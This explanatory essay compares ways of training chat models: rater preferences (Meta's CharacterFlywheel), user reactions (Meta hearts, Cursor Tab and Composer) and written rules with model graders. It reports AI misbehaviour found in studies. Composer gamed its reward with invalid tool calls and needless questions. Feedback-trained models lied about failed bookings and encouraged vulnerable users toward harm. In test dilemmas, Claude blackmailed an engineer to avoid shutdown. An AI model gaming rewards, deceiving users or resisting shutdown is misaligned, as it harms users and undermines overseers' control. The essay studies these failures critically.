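Preference models need fresh data here too. One trained on comparisons up to September 23, 2024 predicted raters' choices with 72.5% accuracy on the September 23 batch but only 57.2% on the October 18 batch, where guessing would give 50%. Adding the October batch to the training data raised accuracy on it to 72.1% and left accuracy on the September batch almost unchanged. Nie and colleagues attribute this to their guidelines, which they kept nearly constant so that old and new judgments wouldn't conflict.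 Language models can also be given written guidelines. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), language models and human raters both labeled pairs, with almost the same instructions.

A set of mostly smaller models learns from the public's behavior. Each predicts one signal: whether the user will continue the conversation within ten minutes, react with a heart, thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or write feedback.

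To train the next version, the team has existing models write several replies to each sampled prompt. The preference model picks the best reply, and the team keeps it if its score is high enough. The team uses the replies kept through this process, called rejection sampling, as examples for supervised fine-tuning. It then applies a small amount of DPO to make urgent fixes to safety and style. Finally, it uses reinforcement learning to train the model directly to write replies that the preference model scores higher.

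Before release, each candidate takes standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, along with checks for faults such as a preachy tone or needless refusals. The preference models also compare its replies with those of the previous version. If it passes, it goes into an A/B test lasting seven days, usually with 10% of traffic on the new version and 10% on the current one. The test has two main measures:

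$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{d_i}{7} \qquad\qquad \text{depth} = \frac{\sum_{i} S_i}{\text{number of users with } S_i > 0}$$

Here *d<sub>i</sub>* is the number of days on which user *i* engaged with the characters, and *S<sub>i</sub>* is that user's total engagement over the week, for example in messages sent. Suppose one of four users chats every day and sends 70 messages, another chats on one day and sends 10, and the other two never start. Breadth is 29% and depth is 40 messages. If the heavy user sends 90 messages, depth rises by a quarter and breadth stays the same. If the light user instead sends nothing, depth rises to 70 while breadth falls to 25%, so a gain in depth means little without the breadth figure.

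After the test, the team releases the version that does best, and its conversations supply the next cycle.

### Results over fifteen versions

Meta launched the product publicly in July 2024, after seven versions. The table gives the A/B results for the next eight, each tested against the version in use at the time. The last two columns show how often the preference model chose the new version's reply over the old one's, first on internal testers' conversations and then on the public's.

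| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth | Preferred, internal | Preferred, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 49.7% | 52.2% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 59.4% | 53.6% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 65.8% | 63.7% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 43.7% | 70.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 57.3% | 58.8% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 57.3% | 68.1% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 50.3% | 55.7% |

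Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight as improvements, but only six rose on both measures. For four of those (10, 11, 13 and 14), both gains were clearly larger than chance would explain.

Some of the gains also came from pictures. Version 9 introduced pictures on request, which raised breadth by 1.7% in an A/B test, about as much as that version gained in total. In version 10 the characters began sending pictures unprompted, which Nie and colleagues call the main source of its gain. The case for rater-led training therefore rests mostly on versions 11, 13 and 14, where the increases were much larger.

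The characters also got better at staying in role. The share of replies that violated a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, as judged by a language model on chats in which internal testers mildly provoked the characters. On a broader set of tests covering all 15 versions, violations fell less, from about 27% to 16%. Nie and colleagues attribute the improvement to raters' tags and rewrites, which is plausible, but they don't report a version trained without this feedback.

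Scores on IFEval, a general test of instruction-following, rose from 59.2% in version 2 to 84.8% in version 7. The character models were mostly catching up with Meta's general-purpose Llama 3 70B, which scored 87.5%. They also lost some ability in other areas. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a hard mathematics test, compared with 68.0% for the general-purpose model.

### Controls on length, emoji and stock phrases

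If raters choose the longer of two replies slightly more often, training can amplify that preference until the model rambles. Meta ran into similar problems with Llama 3, and it removed training examples with too many emoji or exclamation points and limited the share containing phrases such as "I apologize".

CharacterFlywheel did this more systematically. It filtered out pairs whose replies differed too much in length or number of emoji. It also kept a changing list of surface features and compared how often each appeared in chosen and rejected replies, in the replies that rejection sampling kept and discarded, and in the model's output after each training stage. If "I feel like" appeared in 30% of chosen replies but only 10% of rejected ones, for example, the team would have a warning before the model learned to overuse it.

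An experiment by Nie and colleagues showed that cleaning up the reward isn't always enough. They removed every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it, so the language model could gain nothing by using them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. They conclude that the language model was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation and that training amplified the habit. They began cleaning the training prompts too, with a program that removed overused phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown" and repaired broken formatting. Repetitive phrases in live traffic fell by 60%. A length penalty and some changes to DPO together cut the number of replies that ran on without end by 57.8%.

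Control over the data helps most when a fault is specific. The characters often answered Hindi speakers in English, partly because the reward model gave higher scores to English replies to Hindi prompts. The team ordered extra comparisons to correct that bias and added training examples based on real failures. On a deliberately hard set of prompts, the share of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%. Users' reactions would have been poorly suited to fixing this, since a thumbs-down doesn't show that the language was the problem.

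### The failure of version 12

None of these controls prevented a regression in version 12. On the public's conversations, the preference model rated version 12's replies above those of version 11 in 70.7% of comparisons, the highest figure for any version. On internal testers' conversations, it rated version 12 worse than version 11, favoring the new replies only 43.7% of the time. In the A/B test, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%.

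Nie and colleagues diagnose overfitting. Reinforcement learning had pushed the model toward replies unlike those the raters had compared, where the reward model's scores were unreliable. Anthropic's early experiment with two reward models had shown the same effect. The second preference model, which reads replies in pairs, was little help, since it also favored version 12 on public conversations, by 66.8%. That isn't surprising if both reward models learned from the same raters' judgments.

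The team also blames an excess of emoji and says it changed its rater guidelines and data in response. But its own figures show emoji in 16.7% of version 12's replies, down from 20.2% of version 10's, so by that measure emoji can't explain much.

Afterward, the team decided that the preference model should choose a new version's replies less than 65% of the time, and ideally about 60%. A higher rate suggests that training has exploited the reward model's mistakes. A wide gap between internal and public conversations is another warning sign.

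The threshold rests on little evidence. Version 11 had already done well with 66.5% on public conversations. Version 14 reached 68.1% after the team adopted the rule, and it produced the largest gain in breadth of any version. The gap between the two columns looks more informative, since it was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version. But there was only one clear failure to learn from, and almost any rule based on a single case will fit that case.

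Control over raters' data doesn't remove the need to test on users. The failed version, version 12, looked best by the reward model's main measure, but a week of ordinary use showed that it wasn't.

### What Meta used user signals for

Nie and colleagues had hoped to make more use of users' reactions. In a small study, the models that predicted a thumbs-up or a continued conversation ranked versions much as the raters' preference model did. Their scores also generally rose through version 12, so they probably didn't reveal that version's failure either. But the team found four biases that made these models unsafe as a direct target for reinforcement learning.

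Users often don't give a thumbs-up when a character asks a clarifying question, but give one later to the concrete answer. A model trained on thumbs therefore learns to give long answers instead of asking useful questions. Users also tend to react at the end of a conversation, when replies are full of thanks and good wishes, so flattery and farewells get high scores.

The other two biases come from the conversation around the reply. People react positively more often in some activities than in others, for example in romantic role-play compared with requests for images, so a model can predict reactions fairly well by recognizing the activity and ignoring the quality of the reply. It can also rely on the mood of earlier turns, because someone who has enjoyed ten replies will probably like the eleventh.

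The team kept the predictions of continued conversation and thumbs-up, but used them only as additional scores in rejection sampling. There they help rank a handful of replies that existing models have written, so a biased score can do only limited damage. In reinforcement learning the model keeps changing to raise its score, and it could easily learn to say "have a good night" because the phrase raises that score. Nie and colleagues cite version 12 as another reason for the decision, though they don't explain how much user signals contributed to that version's reward.

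This division of labor is sensible, but it doesn't show that raters provide a better reward than users. Showing that would require training the same starting model once on each kind of reward and comparing the two in an A/B test. The team ran such tests for other choices and found, for example, that drawing the prompts for reinforcement learning from the latest version's conversations raised depth by 10.6% compared with prompts from earlier versions.

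### Engagement and benefit

The main objection to CharacterFlywheel is that it targets engagement. Raters ranked replies by how engaging they were, and the A/B tests measured how often and how much people chatted. A character could do well on both by being good company or by being hard to stop talking to. Lambert, in *An Introduction to Character Training*, remarks that work on models' personalities often looks more like a tool for retaining users than a safety measure. Meta also has a commercial reason to want longer conversations. Roytburg (2025), in *Meta just tied your private AI chats to its ad business*, reports the company's plan to use chats with its Meta AI assistant for advertising from December 2025, and an expert's warning that bots designed to keep people talking could come next.

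There is experimental evidence that users can be more engaged by a model without benefiting more from it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to Llama 3.1 70B, the model CharacterFlywheel started from, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity so that some versions sought a relationship with the user, through warmth, humor and talk about themselves, and others avoided one.

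In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Over the month, these versions also left people sadder when conversations ended and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Compared with the colder versions, they were no more helpful, and people's emotional and social health was no better at the end. A seven-day A/B test would measure such a model's appeal while it was still near its peak. However, the participants hadn't sought out a character to talk to, and nobody had trained these models on engagement, so the result shows a risk but doesn't show that Meta's characters had this effect.

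Studies of people who choose AI companions have mixed results. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a similar service, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more involved with their chatbots at the second survey reported lower well-being, which was mainly linked to spending less time with other people in person. The associations were small, and unhappy or isolated people may simply use chatbots more. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites research in which an AI companion relieved loneliness better than journaling or watching YouTube, and about as well as talking to a stranger. In another study it cites, daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer worked better.

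Nie and colleagues can answer part of the objection. Their process reduced preachiness and needless refusals and made characters follow their creators' instructions more closely. Many users would presumably consider these changes improvements. But they can't show that users were better off, because they didn't measure satisfaction over time, loneliness, or what users gave up to spend time chatting.

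A company could run the same cycle but ask raters a different question and test for longer. Lengthening the test would be easier than changing the question. A rater can tell whether a reply is engaging by reading it, but whether another hour of conversation was good for the user depends on parts of the user's life that the rater can't see.

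## The case for learning from users' reactions

Users know what they wanted from an answer and what happened when they used it, while a rater has to guess. A third view therefore holds that a model's users should decide how it changes. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* argues that training on raters' judgments optimizes for preferences that researchers defined, while real users often have different goals and values.

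Users' reactions also arrive faster and in larger numbers than paid ratings. A company that buys comparisons from an outside firm waits weeks for a useful amount. Cursor's Tab model, which predicts a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day. Programmers accept or reject every suggestion it shows, which produces labels faster than any rating team could.

### Choosing a reaction and predicting it

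From the signals its Meta AI chatbot collects, Meta's researchers wanted to choose one that was common enough to train on, easy to read as positive or negative, and related to long-term satisfaction. To check the last, they looked at retention, meaning whether a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after starting. When the share of replies a user marked with a heart (a Love reaction) on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of that user staying were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

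An 8% rise in the odds is modest. If half of new users would have stayed anyway, the rise brings that share to 52%. The researchers allowed for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but someone who already likes it will probably both leave hearts and come back, so the result doesn't show that a model earning more hearts will keep more users.

Hearts are also rare. A user has to press and hold a message to leave one, and only about 0.1% of messages get one, so a random million messages would contain about a thousand. The researchers built a training set of a million examples in which 100,000 had hearts. They then trained a reward model, based on Llama 3 8B, to read up to ten turns of conversation and estimate the probability *p* that a reply would receive a heart. The loss on each example is

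$$-\big[\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

where *y* is 1 if the user left a heart and 0 otherwise. An estimate of 0.2 costs 1.61 if there was a heart and 0.22 if there wasn't.

This loss treats silence as a negative label, although many people who like an answer never press anything. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) identifies this lack of definite negatives as one of two basic problems with such data. The other is that the people who respond aren't a random sample of users.

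Reactions also lack the comparison in a preference pair, since each user sees only one reply. To test how much this matters, Meta's researchers took a public set of preference pairs from Anthropic, kept one reply from each pair along with its label, and trained a reward model on those. It was only 3% less accurate at choosing the better of two replies than a model trained on the full pairs. This is reassuring about the missing comparison, but the labels still came from people who had judged both replies, so the experiment provides little evidence about what it means when a user doesn't react.

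On 5,000 later conversations, the reward model scored a reply that received a heart above one that didn't about 85% of the time. Some of that accuracy could have come from differences in the kind of conversation, which is one of the biases that led Nie and colleagues to keep user signals out of reinforcement learning.

A comparison of whole models gave a stronger result. The researchers had ten versions of the chatbot's model answer the same 10,000 prompts, averaged the predicted scores for each version, and compared each average with the change in hearts during that version's A/B test. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 is a strong correlation. A company could use such a score to reject a version that users would like less, before any of them saw it. However, Meta hadn't trained any of the ten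 versions to raise this score, and a score becomes less trustworthy once models are optimized for it.

### The effects of training on hearts

The researchers next trained Llama 3 70B three times, with weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on the predicted heart. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each reward had its own prompts, such as ordinary user conversations for hearts and harmful requests for safety. The model wrote four replies to each prompt, and training moved it toward the one with the highest score. The researchers then A/B tested all three versions with at least a million prompts each.

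| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in live Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise means roughly 1,280 hearts per million prompts instead of 1,000. The 9.7% rise is much less certain, and its margin of error ranges from under 1% to nearly 19%. Even that range holds only if every prompt is independent, which may not be true because one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts.

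*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports losses in helpfulness of 4% and 16%. Those percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model's scores have no natural zero. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a better idea of their size by converting differences in score into preference rates. A drop of 0.07 implies that raters would prefer the original model's reply about 52% of the time, and a drop of 0.25 implies about 56%. A supporter of user feedback could also object that the raters' standard is itself in dispute. That objection is fair for helpfulness, but it doesn't account for the extra safety violations or the change in the model's manners.

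Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to have one. The model with the highest weight wrote "bye" about four times as often as the baseline, sometimes adding "sending love". When one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye each time. The researchers report no visible reward hacking at the lower weight, but that model still wrote "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline, and it answered one user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting and wishing them a wonderful day. Both models ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline.

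The reward model also sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals, because people seldom react warmly when a chatbot turns them down. Filtering such examples out of the training data barely helped, and the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this bias. Users can also leave dishonest feedback to push a model in a chosen direction.

The predicted heart was also poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers, and the researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. That is a much smaller role for users than in the original argument. The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The researchers suggest rewarding a predicted heart only when the reply also scores high on helpfulness. This threshold would prevent warmth from making up for an unhelpful answer, as it can when the two scores are combined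 in a weighted sum.

### Accepted suggestions in Cursor Tab

Programmers react to code suggestions as part of their work, which avoids some of the trouble with hearts. In Cursor's editor, a programmer accepts a suggestion from Tab by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company turns those decisions into a reward. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

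$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so a model that maximizes the reward will make no suggestion when its estimate of *p* is lower. A company that wanted fewer interruptions could set the rewards at 0.6 and −0.4, which raises the threshold to 40%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the length of the suggestion and whether it leads to further ones elsewhere in the code.

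Training makes rewarded suggestions more likely and penalized ones less likely. The calculation behind each update is exact only for suggestions from the model's current version, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and collect users' reactions to it. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and people accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The gain came almost entirely from removing unwanted suggestions, and these figures don't show that the accepted code was any better. Paid raters would have trouble producing the same gain, because whether a suggestion is an interruption depends on what the programmer was about to type.

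### Composer's five-hour cycle

Cursor later applied the same approach to Composer, a model that carries out larger coding tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. Developers usually train such models in simulated coding environments. Jackson and colleagues argue that the computer is fairly easy to simulate but the user isn't, and that training on live sessions makes simulating the user unnecessary.

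Each cycle starts with billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from people's sessions with the current version. Cursor converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, tests the new version and releases it if it shows no serious regression. The whole cycle can take as little as five hours. The team wants that speed because the rewards are already noisy, and data from an older version would make it easier to push a behavior past the point where it helps.

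In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give sample sizes or margins of error. Users may also have complained less simply because they waited less.

Training on live sessions also taught Composer two ways of avoiding bad rewards. One was to write invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. A tool call is an instruction that other software carries out, such as opening a file or running a command, and Cursor originally discarded any example in which the call was invalid. Suppose a successful task earns 1, a failed one earns −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of success. A real attempt has an expected reward of −0.6, while an invalid call has no effect on training. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures, which made a real attempt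 the better choice again.

The other trick was to ask needless clarifying questions to avoid risky edits. Cursor wants some questions, because requests can be ambiguous, but asking more never became a disadvantage because of a quirk in the reward. The team therefore changed the reward.

Meta's chatbot, by contrast, asked fewer questions after training. Neither its reward nor Composer's measured whether a question was needed. Meta's reward used hearts, which users tended to send after farewells, while Composer's penalized bad edits but did not penalize questions.

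### Reactions and consequences

A heart records a user's reaction when they read an answer, whereas an edit that stays in the code reflects what happened after the programmer relied on the answer. A programmer may admire a piece of code at first and delete it an hour later when it breaks.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how much the timing of ratings matters for shopping advice. They trained two versions of Llama 3 8B as a sales assistant, with another language model playing the customers. One version learned from ratings the simulated customers gave straight after the conversation. The other learned from ratings they gave after a simulated purchase, when they knew more about what they had bought.

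The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one assistant or the other. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the assistant which products met it. They rated the assistant once after deciding what to buy, and again after learning whether the product met the requirement.

| Result with human participants | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
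|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |

A decision scores −1 if the product fails the requirement, 0 if the customer buys nothing, and up to 1 if the product is suitable, depending on how its price compares with the cheapest suitable option. On average, then, people who used the assistant trained on immediate ratings would have been better off buying nothing, but their first ratings showed almost no sign of this. The study covered only ten shopping scenarios in which the assistant had information that the customer couldn't check. The gap is therefore probably smaller in ordinary conversation, though the study is a fair model of the guest who asks about a refund.

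Some signals fall between a reaction and a consequence. Pressing Tab to accept a suggestion changes the programmer's own file, but the programmer can still delete the code a minute later. GitHub first trained its Copilot coding assistant to maximize the acceptance rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company realized this could favor many short, simple suggestions. It added other targets, including the number of accepted characters that remain in the code, and its new model raised that number by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

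Consequences can be misleading too. An early version of GitHub's model padded its code with unnecessary comments after reinforcement learning favored longer suggestions. Comments don't affect how code runs, so programmers could easily leave them in a file, and they would count as a success.

In customer service, the natural outcome to measure is whether the problem was solved. Intercom used such outcomes in reinforcement learning for its support model Fin Apex 1.0, according to VentureBeat. Fin reports that the next version, Apex 2.0, has 8.6% more confirmed resolutions and 16.5% fewer hallucinations (invented statements). Apex 2.0 had a stronger base model as well as new training data, so the improvement can't all be attributed to training on outcomes. The timing of the measurement also matters, because a guest who has just been falsely promised a full refund may agree that her problem is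 solved before she learns that she will get only half the money.

Waiting longer would catch that mistake, but it has drawbacks. Composer gets most of its feedback within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to bring feedback less often but make it clearer, because users will judge a finished result. Retention takes even longer to measure, and *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* warns that it is much harder to predict than a heart reaction. A user may read hundreds of replies over two weeks, so it is hard to tell which ones made them stay.

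### Whether users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live use gives a model more ways to hack its reward, but argue that such hacking is harder to get away with. A model that cheats on a simulated test just gets a higher score, whereas people with work to do are "less forgiving", so each trick in effect becomes a bug report.

Their examples offer only limited support for this. The team found the needless questions through monitoring, and Jackson and colleagues don't say that the team found either trick because of complaints. Broken tool calls presumably annoyed programmers, but Cursor was discarding those cases, so the annoyance couldn't affect the reward. Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. That is true by definition, but both tricks arose because the reward didn't capture what users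 wanted.

Users also have to be able to see the cheating. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad feedback when the model admitted the error. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip. A real traveler might not discover the lie until they got to the airport, long after giving a thumbs-up.

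In another task, simulated users talked about personal problems, such as a temptation to use drugs. Some had backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and these users rewarded the model for encouraging them. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them and encourage the harmful behavior, while giving everyone else sensible advice. In an A/B test that averaged everyone's ratings, this would have looked like an improvement.

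These users were language models, and the researchers designed their feedback to be exploitable. The experiment therefore shows what this kind of training can produce, but not how often it happens in a real product. It also suggests that Cursor's argument holds up best for problems users notice quickly. Code that crashes will annoy a programmer immediately, and the programmer will probably delete it. But a security flaw can stay in the same file for months, and the edit that introduced it will be rewarded for lasting.

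### Learning from what users write next

Research in 2026 has turned to a richer source than hearts or clicks, the next message a user sends. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train on these messages without labels or a reward model. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, the model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they wanted only yes or no. The method shows the model the original question again together with the objection, and measures how this changes the probability of each token in the original answer:

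$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here *x* is the conversation, *o* is the user's next message and *y<sub>i</sub>* is the *i*th token of the answer. If the objection cuts the probability of the comma after "YES" from 0.5 to 0.05, *A* is −2.3, and training makes that comma less likely when the model hasn't seen the objection. The method uses only conversations in which the user wrote back, so silence doesn't count as a negative label. A message that only changes the subject should barely change the probabilities.

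Kleine Buening and colleagues trained models on 14,000 public conversations between people and GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4. Qwen3 8B's scores rose on all five benchmarks, though mostly by small amounts. Its score for following precise instructions, for example, rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. The smaller Qwen3 4B gained 8.2 points on a test of general answer quality but lost 1.2 on hard mathematics and coding prompts. These results are weaker evidence than Cursor's or Meta's tests because no users tried the new models.

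Users' complaints also seem to contain information that a model can't supply by itself. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, asked models to improve flawed answers with and without the user's feedback. On 1,000 real cases, feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3 8B. A language model judged whether the problems were fixed, and its judgments on these cases agreed only weakly with a human check. The result is more convincing for answers that the researchers had damaged on purpose, where agreement was high. Simulated feedback on those answers raised the share fixed from 86% to 96% for Gemini and from 43% to 78% for Qwen.

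They then took the cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which revision was better. For Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, it chose the corrected answer in 55% of the damaged cases and 34% of the real ones. A company that used such a judge to evaluate user feedback could easily conclude that the feedback wasn't worth having.

Much of the feedback applied only to the person who gave it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues mention a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. By their filter's estimate, only 47.9% of complaints in real conversations should change the answer for everyone who asks the same question. Training a shared model on the rest would impose individual users' preferences on everyone.

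## The case for written rules and model graders, with people checking

Supporters of written rules want the company to decide before training which complaints should change the model's answers for everyone, and to write that decision in plain sentences, because otherwise it depends on whatever pattern emerges from thousands of labels. Language models would do most of the grading, using rules written by people, who would also check how the models apply them.

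Suppose the company in the refund example decides that its assistant may no longer promise refunds and must pass such requests to a support worker. Every preference pair in which the preferred answer clearly promises a refund is now mislabeled. Someone has to find those pairs, relabel them and retrain the reward model. With a written rule, the company edits one sentence and the grader applies the new version to the next batch of answers.

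A rule is also easier to inspect and object to than tens of thousands of ranked answers, because nobody can say exactly what standard the answers add up to. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes this case for the Model Spec, the company's public rules for its models. Published rules help people tell a bug from intended behavior and force the company to make any change explicit. OpenAI also argues that smarter models will still need rules, because what a model should refuse is partly a question of values, and an instruction as short as "be helpful and safe" would leave that question to the model.

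### From a rule to a reward

For example, a company may require its assistant to look up a booking's own terms before promising a refund. The company collects prompts where this rule matters, and a person or a model writes a short rubric for each one, explaining what the rule requires in that case. For one booking, the reply might have to offer a refund of half the price, and a vague promise would fail. The model being trained writes several replies to each prompt. A grader reads the rule, the conversation, the rubric and one reply, and returns a score.

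The company can use that score directly as the reward, or it can pair up replies, mark the higher-scoring one in each pair as preferred, and train a reward model on the pairs. The rest of the process is the same as in RLHF, including the penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a grader of this kind, which OpenAI uses to measure how well its models follow the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking scores each answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the answer counts as compliant if the median score is 6 or 7. An answer with scores of 4, 5, 6, 6 and 7 passes, but it would fail if one of the 6s were a 5.

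The grader could work from the Model Spec alone, but Guo and Wolfe found that rubrics made it more accurate for little extra human work. In one of their tests, a developer sets up a bot that must always reply with a single haiku, and a user asks it for three to choose from. Under the rubric, only a single haiku complies. A rater comparing answers might easily prefer the three haiku, since the user asked for three.

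Anthropic introduced the general approach in 2022 under the name Constitutional AI. According to Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, a model first learned to criticize and revise its own answers using a list of principles. In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, a model used the principles to choose the more harmless of two answers. These choices replaced all human labels for harmlessness, but people still labeled helpfulness. Anthropic reports that the resulting model was more helpful and more harmless than one trained with RLHF. In 2023, Google researchers trained models on AI-generated preference labels for summaries and helpful dialogue, and people liked these models about as much as models trained on human labels.

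### Anthropic's constitution in training

Anthropic has since replaced its list of principles with a much longer document, also called *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which gives reasons for most of its guidance. According to Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution*, Claude uses the document to produce training data: texts that teach its content, conversations where it might apply, answers consistent with it, and rankings of possible answers.

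Askell and colleagues agree that clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder for a manipulative user to get around. They reserve such rules mainly for cases where mistakes would be very serious. Elsewhere they prefer judgment, partly because of how training generalizes. A model that learns to always recommend professional help when someone discusses their feelings, even when this doesn't help the person, might learn more broadly to protect itself first. They acknowledge that relying on judgment has a drawback. It is harder to check whether an answer shows good judgment than whether it contains one haiku, so the more a company relies on judgment, the less it gains from having rules that people can inspect.

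Anthropic has some evidence that reasons help. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. It misbehaved 22% of the time. The researchers then trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios, using a model grader to keep only transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. This lowered the rate only to 15%. Choosing transcripts with the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF worked even worse, which Kutasov and colleagues attribute to that model's poor sense of proper behavior in such situations.

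A much smaller set of conversations worked better. In these, a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. Claude drafts a reply, rereads the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrites the reply to fit that section. Training on the rewritten replies reduced misbehavior to about 1%, compared with 19% without the final rewrite. The test dilemmas put the model itself under pressure, so it had to apply what it had learned from advising users to its own situation. This is good evidence for using a written document to improve training examples. It is weaker evidence for using one to score answers during reinforcement learning, and Kutasov and colleagues list making rewards consistent with the constitution as future work.

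Most of the data Anthropic used to make Claude 4 helpful, honest and harmless was still ordinary RLHF data from chats. Kutasov and colleagues blame the blackmail largely on the fact that this data had no examples of a model using tools to act by itself.

### OpenAI's Model Spec and its human checks

OpenAI trains its models toward the Model Spec but doesn't publish a step-by-step method. It says that different behaviors need different techniques, and that the Spec usually describes behavior up to three months ahead of the company's current models. OpenAI is more specific about testing, where people have a clearly defined job.

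The test set has 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. Models helped write the prompts and rubrics, and at least one researcher reviewed every prompt. People also labeled made-up answers as compliant or not, and the team compared those labels with the grader's verdicts. When the two differed, a further review determined whether the rubric, the grader or the human label was wrong. This much checking is practical for a company because one checked rubric can score any number of answers.

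By this measure, compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%. Part of the rise reflects changes to the Model Spec after the older models were trained. GPT-5 Thinking was also the grader, which may have raised its score, since language models tend to rate their own writing favorably. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute numbers too seriously, because the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how often such cases come up.

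How a company applies its standards can matter as much as the standards themselves. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) compared labels from a rule-based system with those from a model judge on 443 pairs of answers. The two methods agreed on 350 pairs and chose opposite answers on the other 93, about one in five. The same language model supplied the inputs to the rules and acted as the judge, so some of the agreement may reflect that model's quirks.

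### Errors a grader overlooks

A model grader can replace a person's correction only if it can identify a corrected answer. The most direct test of this is the experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, in which models revised flawed answers with and without a user's feedback.

They took 500 difficult questions, mostly about code, mathematics and logic, and damaged a good answer to each in four ways. One change reversed cause and effect, another swapped a key name or number, and another inverted a logical condition. The last removed a crucial detail, so a command meant to delete inactive accounts might delete every account. A model also wrote short, casual complaints about each error.

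The table compares the results for these planted errors with those for real complaints. An automatic check decided whether each revision had fixed the problem. The last column shows how often the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred the revision made with feedback when only that revision had fixed the problem.

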